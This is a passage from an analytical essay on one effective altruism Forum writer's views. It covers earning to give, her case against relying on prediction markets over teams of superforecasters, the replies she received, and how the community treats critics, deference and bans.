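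Comparative advantage also changes over time. Another Forum user noted that the community had at various times been short of web developers, AI strategy researchers and operations staff. Someone who retrains to fill a current shortage may find it has ended by the time they are ready. This objection counts against chasing currently fashionable roles and supports Melchin's later advice to build broad skills.

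*The career and the community* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that people can usually make the biggest difference later in their careers, so the community overrates new graduates who go straight into EA organisations. Its warning that many people build career capital without ever using it for their real goals also applies to Melchin's advice.

### Earning to give

Donating avoids some of these difficulties. A donor can switch from malaria to pandemics immediately, while a malaria researcher might need years of retraining. Donors are also harder to replace. One reader of *My mistakes on the path to impact* pointed out that a person who takes a sought-after EA job adds only the difference between their work and that of the next-best applicant. If they take an ordinary job and donate instead, almost all of the money is extra, because whoever would otherwise have had that job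 would probably not have given it away.

By 2023 Melchin had applied this reasoning to herself. After three and a half years in the Civil Service, her pay had risen by about 135%, and she considered the direct impact of her work "trivial" compared with what she could donate. She looked at some jobs with more direct impact that year, but few interested her and none worked out. One longtermist organisation had earlier rejected her because she was not convinced of longtermism.

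In one comment, she put the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at around £2,500, which meant that donating a tenth of an average graduate salary could save dozens of lives over a career. Someone who earns £30,000 a year for 40 years and gives a tenth would donate £120,000, enough to save 48 lives at that price, or 30 if saving a life cost £4,000.

When somebody asked about earning to give on the Forum, Melchin answered that becoming a charity entrepreneur would probably be better for a person who could do it. But she thought most people would have no compelling way to work on a problem directly, and she called earning and donating as much as possible "a great path" for them.

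She complained in 2023 that the community was "no longer as supportive" of people who want to do good mainly through donations, and doubted she would have come to her own view if she had joined more recently. Commenters on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had noticed the same thing four years earlier. One wished that EA had not made earning to give "so uncool", and worried that too few people controlled the movement's funding. But Gertler said that nearly everyone he knew in EA admired donors.

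The change in attitude came partly from longtermism. The pseudonymous job applicant had taken the community's message to be that the long-term future matters most and does not lack funding, which made earning to give seem pointless. That reasoning is much less persuasive to someone with Melchin's doubts. A donor who prioritizes present people can always give usefully to charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which can use a lot more money.

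In a later comment, D_M_x was more hopeful. She wrote that many organisations need money, "no matter the cause area", and that communities around effective giving and earning to give "are growing again". She gave no figures. In 2023 she had said that Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income, was becoming more active and holding events. A Forum post about ten years of earning to give, published in November 2023, has since received 726 points. These are signs of interest, but we would need the number of active donors and the amounts they gave in 2025 and 2026 to tell whether giving had grown.

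Her claim about every cause area looks too broad. In the February 2026 discussion about jobs, one participant assumed that funding was available and asked why organisations were not using it to hire. Extra donations would do little for an organisation in that position, though they could still pay for mosquito nets.

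## How should the community form its judgments and treat its critics?

Melchin came to regret deferring to a vague consensus about her career. She had already questioned another consensus in *Against prediction markets*. Many people in EA had told her, or implied, that a prediction market was the best way to forecast, and she thought a lot of them did not know the arguments against it.

### Markets and teams of forecasters

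The case for prediction markets is that they pay people to correct mistakes. Suppose a contract that pays £1 if a candidate wins trades at 60p, which implies a 60% chance. Somebody with good reason to think the chance is 70% can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. A market is efficient if its price reflects all available information.

D_M_x began with a forecasting tournament held by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, on geopolitical questions that would resolve within a couple of years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, and tried several methods. His prediction markets beat the simple average of people's guesses, as well as most individuals and most teams. But some people, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, had exceptionally good records. They sometimes beat the markets individually, and teams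 of them did so consistently.

Ordinary teams often beat the markets too, once Tetlock "extremized" their estimates by pushing them closer to 0 or 100%. This works because team members rarely share everything they know. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a separate clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but a person who knew both clues would say about 84%. If both had found the same clue, 70% would already be right, so extremizing helps much less when people have similar information.

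Tetlock's colleagues in finance objected that his markets had too few traders and no real money at stake, and he thought they might be right. Melchin's second argument was that many real markets would have similar weaknesses. In an office market on when Mark will finish a project, a colleague who thinks the price is far too optimistic could win a few pounds by saying so, but would annoy Mark. Melchin still expected such a market to do better than an average of the staff's guesses.

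Distant events create a further problem, because a bet ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. Suppose that a contract pays £1 if a party wins an election three years away, and that the party's true chance is 52%. At a price of 50p, £1,000 buys 2,000 contracts, which would pay £1,040 on average. In an index fund growing by 5% a year, the same £1,000 would become about £1,158. Buying contracts would beat the index fund only if the price fell below about 45p, and betting against the party would beat it only if the price rose above about 59p. Any price in between could last, even if every trader knew the true chance. An exchange could reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds.

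Melchin's last example was a large market that had gone wrong. During the 2012 US presidential election, prices on the exchange Intrade differed from those on other markets by enough to offer a riskless profit. If Obama costs 60p on one exchange and Romney costs 30p on another, buying both costs 90p and returns £1 whichever candidate wins. In an efficient market, traders would quickly remove such a gap. It lasted because a single trader kept betting on Romney, losing millions. Melchin thought the trader was most likely trying to make Romney look stronger, since published odds can influence voters.

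### The replies to her argument

The economist Robin Hanson, who has proposed giving prediction markets a role in government, was among those who replied. Under his proposal, as described in the Works in Progress article *Why prediction markets aren't popular*, markets would predict each policy's effects, and citizens would vote only on their values.

Hanson told Melchin that she was comparing prediction markets with perfection, when advocates claim only that the markets would improve on current practice. He had made the same complaint two months earlier about Thicke, a critic of prediction markets in science. *Who's afraid of prediction markets?* (2018) treats the complaint as unfair to Thicke, but agrees with Hanson that Thicke's objections were "more theoretical than actual". The complaint is even less fair to Melchin, who had named a rival method and cited a tournament in which that method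 did better.

Melchin agreed that prediction markets often improve on current practice, and assumed that people outside "libertarian-friendly circles" underrate them. Her claim was about EA, where she thought people often suggested a market before any other alternative. Hanson answered that organisations almost never use prediction markets, so it is hard to believe they are overused. Melchin replied that people advocated them too much, which is a different problem. Markets are a hassle to set up, so an office that considers only a market usually ends up with nothing, and never discusses a simpler method it might have adopted.

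Hanson replied that most of the cost comes from setting up a system, and that adding another question then costs little. He also rejected Melchin's suggestion of hiring Tetlock's top 30 superforecasters, because outsiders know too little about most organisations, and said he would rather ask a handful of the organisation's own staff. His argument for asking staff is persuasive for questions about internal deadlines, but it also favours Melchin's preferred method, since a handful of staff can pool what they know in a meeting without trading contracts. Another commenter thought that any market with at least 20 traders would on average match the alternatives, but conceded that something simpler usually works well enough inside an office.

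Her preferred method also has a weakness, because it requires someone to choose the experts in advance, which a market does not. One reader asked how anyone could identify superforecasters in a new field without a long record of forecasts there, and suspected that some superforecasters had merely been lucky.

The two sides never settled how accurate political markets are. Hanson said accuracy studies showed that political betting had beaten the alternatives actually in use. Melchin asked for a link to the studies because she had found no obvious advantage over polls in a quick search, but nobody in the thread supplied one. She also suggested comparing the markets with a stronger benchmark, a group of experts like the election forecaster Nate Silver working together.

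Another commenter relayed Hanson's view that manipulators can make a market more accurate. A person who pushes a price away from the truth offers a profit to anyone who knows better. If a candidate's real chance is 30% and a manipulator keeps the price at 45p, informed traders can expect to gain 15p on every contract they sell, so more of them will trade. Melchin answered that her final goal was the good that forecasts do, not accuracy itself, and that she was weighing accuracy against manipulation of the world outside the market. The commenter could not see what concern was left if manipulation improved accuracy on balance.

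*We Shouldn't Want a World Run by Prediction Markets*, a New York Times opinion piece from early 2026, describes threats over a bet on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. The messages gave a writer named Fabian half an hour to "correct your attempt at influence". Polymarket condemned the intimidation and banned the accounts involved. The piece also mentions two Israelis, a reservist and a civilian, whom prosecutors had accused of using classified information to bet on the 2025 war with Iran.

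Neither case shows that the prices were wrong. Bets based on secret information may even make the prices more accurate, which supports Hanson's argument about accuracy. But even when the prices are accurate, these bettors harm people outside the market or give away information that a government wants to protect. The cases therefore support Melchin's concern about manipulation of the outside world more than her claim that large markets forecast badly.

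Melchin had always made an exception for very large prediction markets. One reader imagined markets on the scale of the New York Stock Exchange, where firms would recruit and train superforecasters and work out how far to extremize their estimates. These markets would then incorporate the method that had outperformed prediction markets in Tetlock's experiments. Melchin was excited by the idea, but thought in 2018 that such markets were a long way off.

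They are closer now. In November 2025 the chief executive of Kalshi, another major exchange, said its long-term vision was to "financialize everything". But large sums bet on wars and elections do not help a small charity that wants to know whether its project will finish on time. Another of Melchin's readers had observed that people in EA, despite their enthusiasm, could not get more than a few bets on any one question. Her argument therefore remains strongest for small organisations and obscure questions, where she thought people in EA most often suggested a market without comparing it with alternatives.

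Other Forum users later took up her complaint. *Prediction markets are somewhat overrated within EA* accepts that markets are useful in some circumstances but says their flaws deserve more attention. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* goes much further. It estimates that forecasting still receives tens of millions of dollars a year and attributes this mainly to forecasting's place in the community's culture. Melchin had given a milder version of that explanation when she said that "let's just do a prediction market!" sounds more exciting than a team discussion. Unlike the second writer, she wanted people to forecast by better methods and did not suggest that they stop.

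### What disagreement can cost

Good judgment in a community, like good forecasting, depends on people saying what they know. In January 2023, a software engineer who worked on LessWrong, a discussion site closely connected to EA, posted *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*. The engineer kept meeting people who were afraid to publish criticism in case it annoyed an important funder, and thought most of them overestimated the danger. The engineer argued that they should publish even if it did lose them funding, because other people can respond to an intolerant funder only if they see both the criticism and the refusal of money. The engineer admitted to being in a comfortable position, with an industry career to go back to.

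Melchin replied that she used to have the same view of the danger. She had put other people's fears down to social anxiety and thought them "pretty irrational", which she was now ashamed of. In 2022 she had applied on a whim to the longtermist organisation that turned her down. She did not mind the immediate rejection and described her dealings with the organisation as kind and professional. She realised only later that the frightened people had been "more correct than I previously thought". She still believed that silence was harmful, but now accepted that speaking up could harm people too, especially those who depend on EA grants or jobs.

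This is a single rejection, and the reason was Melchin's lack of belief in longtermism, which is not quite the same as punishment for criticizing it. An organisation that exists to improve the long-term future has some reason to want staff who believe in that purpose. But her doubts were public, and an applicant who needs the job may reasonably conclude that it is safer to keep such doubts private. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a Forum post about anonymous accounts, expresses the hope that people are greatly exaggerating the risk of losing jobs over their Forum comments. Melchin's experience suggests that the risk is real for at least one kind of opinion.

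Grants may be different. Deogin (2022) asked in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* whether anyone had ever lost a grant for disagreeing with EA in public. The commenter Habryka, who had evaluated applications for EA Funds, said he had complained in many of his notes that applicants seemed too conformist. He had seen "basically nothing" that he could meaningfully call punishing dissent. But he thought that grantmakers struggle to assess ideas expressed in unfamiliar terms, and that some of them find such ideas embarrassing. A critic could lose a grant for these reasons even if nobody intended to punish criticism.

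Melchin appreciated being told honestly why an organisation had rejected her, and she was reluctant to tell her story because she did not want organisations to stop giving applicants such reasons. The engineer suggested supporting people who suffer for making careful criticisms, perhaps with prizes for early critics whom others had ignored. Melchin, posting as D_M_x, had defended similar support in another discussion, where somebody asked why a person who wanted to do the most good should care how EA would treat him if he failed. She answered that "human beings need social support to thrive", and she thought the community should still support people who failed.

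A smaller remedy is to separate disagreement from disapproval. On parts of the Forum, users can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment and whether it is worth reading. Habryka described this as a way to let people write unpopular things without suffering for it. Melchin thought it was a pity that short posts did not seem to have this feature.

### The critique that newcomers read

The movement was using her doubts about longtermism to teach beginners in the same year that the organisation rejected her. In *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!*, Dalton, Rothman and the CEA Groups Team (2022) of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) introduced a new edition that included criticism in each session's further readings. Roughly half of the material was about general principles and 30% about longtermism and existential risk, with 10% each for animal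 welfare and global health.

Dalton and colleagues thought this was close to the average view of the most engaged members. They did not want newcomers to "read the room" and guess which cause they were supposed to prefer, and they hoped the criticism and a chapter on forming one's own views would prevent this. The quality of the criticism therefore mattered a lot, because if the main objection to longtermism is a short personal essay, a beginner may conclude that nobody has a better one.

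This is why Melchin was dismayed to find her post in the Handbook. Max Dalton answered, "Honestly, I kind of agree!" He thought her piece was good, but he had asked around and had not found enough high-quality criticism of longtermism from an EA perspective. She did not know of any either. She said she would want a better critique to argue from several value systems, examine the evidence on which causes deserve priority, and be much more thorough than hers.

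Such a critique takes months to write, and fewer sceptics will have the time if the organisations that pay for this kind of research hire mainly people who already accept longtermism. This plausibly explains part of the shortage, although Dalton did not give it as the reason, and critics can also work at universities or in their spare time.

### Whether members defer to a few leaders

Deogin asked these questions in response to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest funders. Deogin had assumed that members of the movement deferred to a small, unaccountable group because that group was uniquely good at making decisions and noticing risks, but the events of 2022 destroyed that confidence.

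In response to Deogin's claim about deference in EA, Melchin asked, "Is this actually true right now?" She mostly saw individuals making their own decisions. Giving to EA Funds, where other people choose the grants, seemed to her an example of deference, but she had no figures on how many donors did this and how many chose for themselves. She also asked whether Deogin thought EA was worse than comparable movements or simply ought to meet a higher standard. She added that people who thought the leaders had decided badly did not have to admire them.

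Greg Colbourn replied that a very small number of people controlled the vast bulk of EA's funds, through Open Philanthropy and, until the week before, the FTX Future Fund. He said the same of admission to the main conferences, and thought that big book projects and dealings with the media were fairly centralised too. Neel Nanda objected that the Future Fund had let a large group of outsiders, called regranters, recommend grants. Colbourn, who had been a regranter, answered that they had influence but no control, because the fund's team of five could veto their choices. The team had approved 11 of his 21 recommendations, but only 32% of the money he had recommended.

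Colbourn's answer is convincing about money, but it does not contradict what Melchin said about judgment. A researcher who disagrees with everyone at Open Philanthropy is not deferring to it, but may still need its grant to do the work. Having more funders would reduce that dependence, but better thinking by individual members would not. The dependence explains how Melchin could see people thinking for themselves and, two months later, write that critics had good reason to worry about their jobs.

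Others in the thread disagreed about whether EA had a leadership. Michael_PJ saw a loose community with a few influential people. Stefan Schubert thought this overstated how decentralised EA is, since CEA could keep people out of the main conferences and off the Forum. Michael_PJ eventually suggested arguing about specific proposals, such as barring anyone from holding positions at more than one funding body. This is more useful than disputing the word "leadership", because members can say exactly which power they want to limit and who would have to agree.

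### Hero-worship and bans

Melchin also doubted that excessive admiration was a problem specific to EA. Ben Millwood had worried in a Forum post that members keep their criticisms of prominent people to themselves, which makes the community look more worshipful than it is. Melchin expected age to be one of the strongest predictors of hero-worship and asked whether anyone knew people in their thirties who were prone to it. She called it "a young people problem" and noted that EA is full of young people. She liked Millwood's advice to tell newcomers that respected people have bad ideas as well as good ones, but thought it would work better if the person giving it remembered how young the listener was.

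One reader added that older members had known the current "heroes" as much less impressive university students. That suggests the cause is time in the community rather than age, since a forty-year-old who joined today would not have those memories either. Millwood replied that the link with age was plausible, but he was not sure it should change what he did. He would still judge whether people were making this mistake by what they said. He also pointed out that a false appearance of agreement probably does more harm to EA's credibility with older people. Melchin's own history fits her view, because the deference she described in *My mistakes on the path to impact* began while she was a student. But neither she nor her readers had data on age, and even if she is right, a movement that recruits at universities has to deal with the problem.

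Melchin wanted CEA, the central organisation, to make more use of its power to ban people. She wrote that it has "a pretty high bar" for doing so, and she favoured lowering it. She also wanted CEA to tell members plainly how high the bar is, because they might otherwise assume that anyone still in the community must be safe. In Michael_PJ's experience, the most serious bans came after several documented cases of serious wrongdoing and kept people off the Forum and out of CEA's conferences for a while.

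A lower bar would protect some people sooner, but it would also lead to more mistakes and give more discretion to an organisation that some members already considered too powerful. Critics would have particular reason to worry if CEA applied it to opinions as well as dangerous conduct. In the comments on *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, moderators banned a new user for a month over a one-line comment on genetic determinism that they considered a provocation. One reader called the ban unusually harsh, and another argued that the downvotes had already made the community's view clear. Melchin wanted more bans for safety, which does not require a lower bar for unwelcome opinions. Her second proposal, to explain the existing bar more clearly, would help members judge the risk for themselves without excluding anyone.
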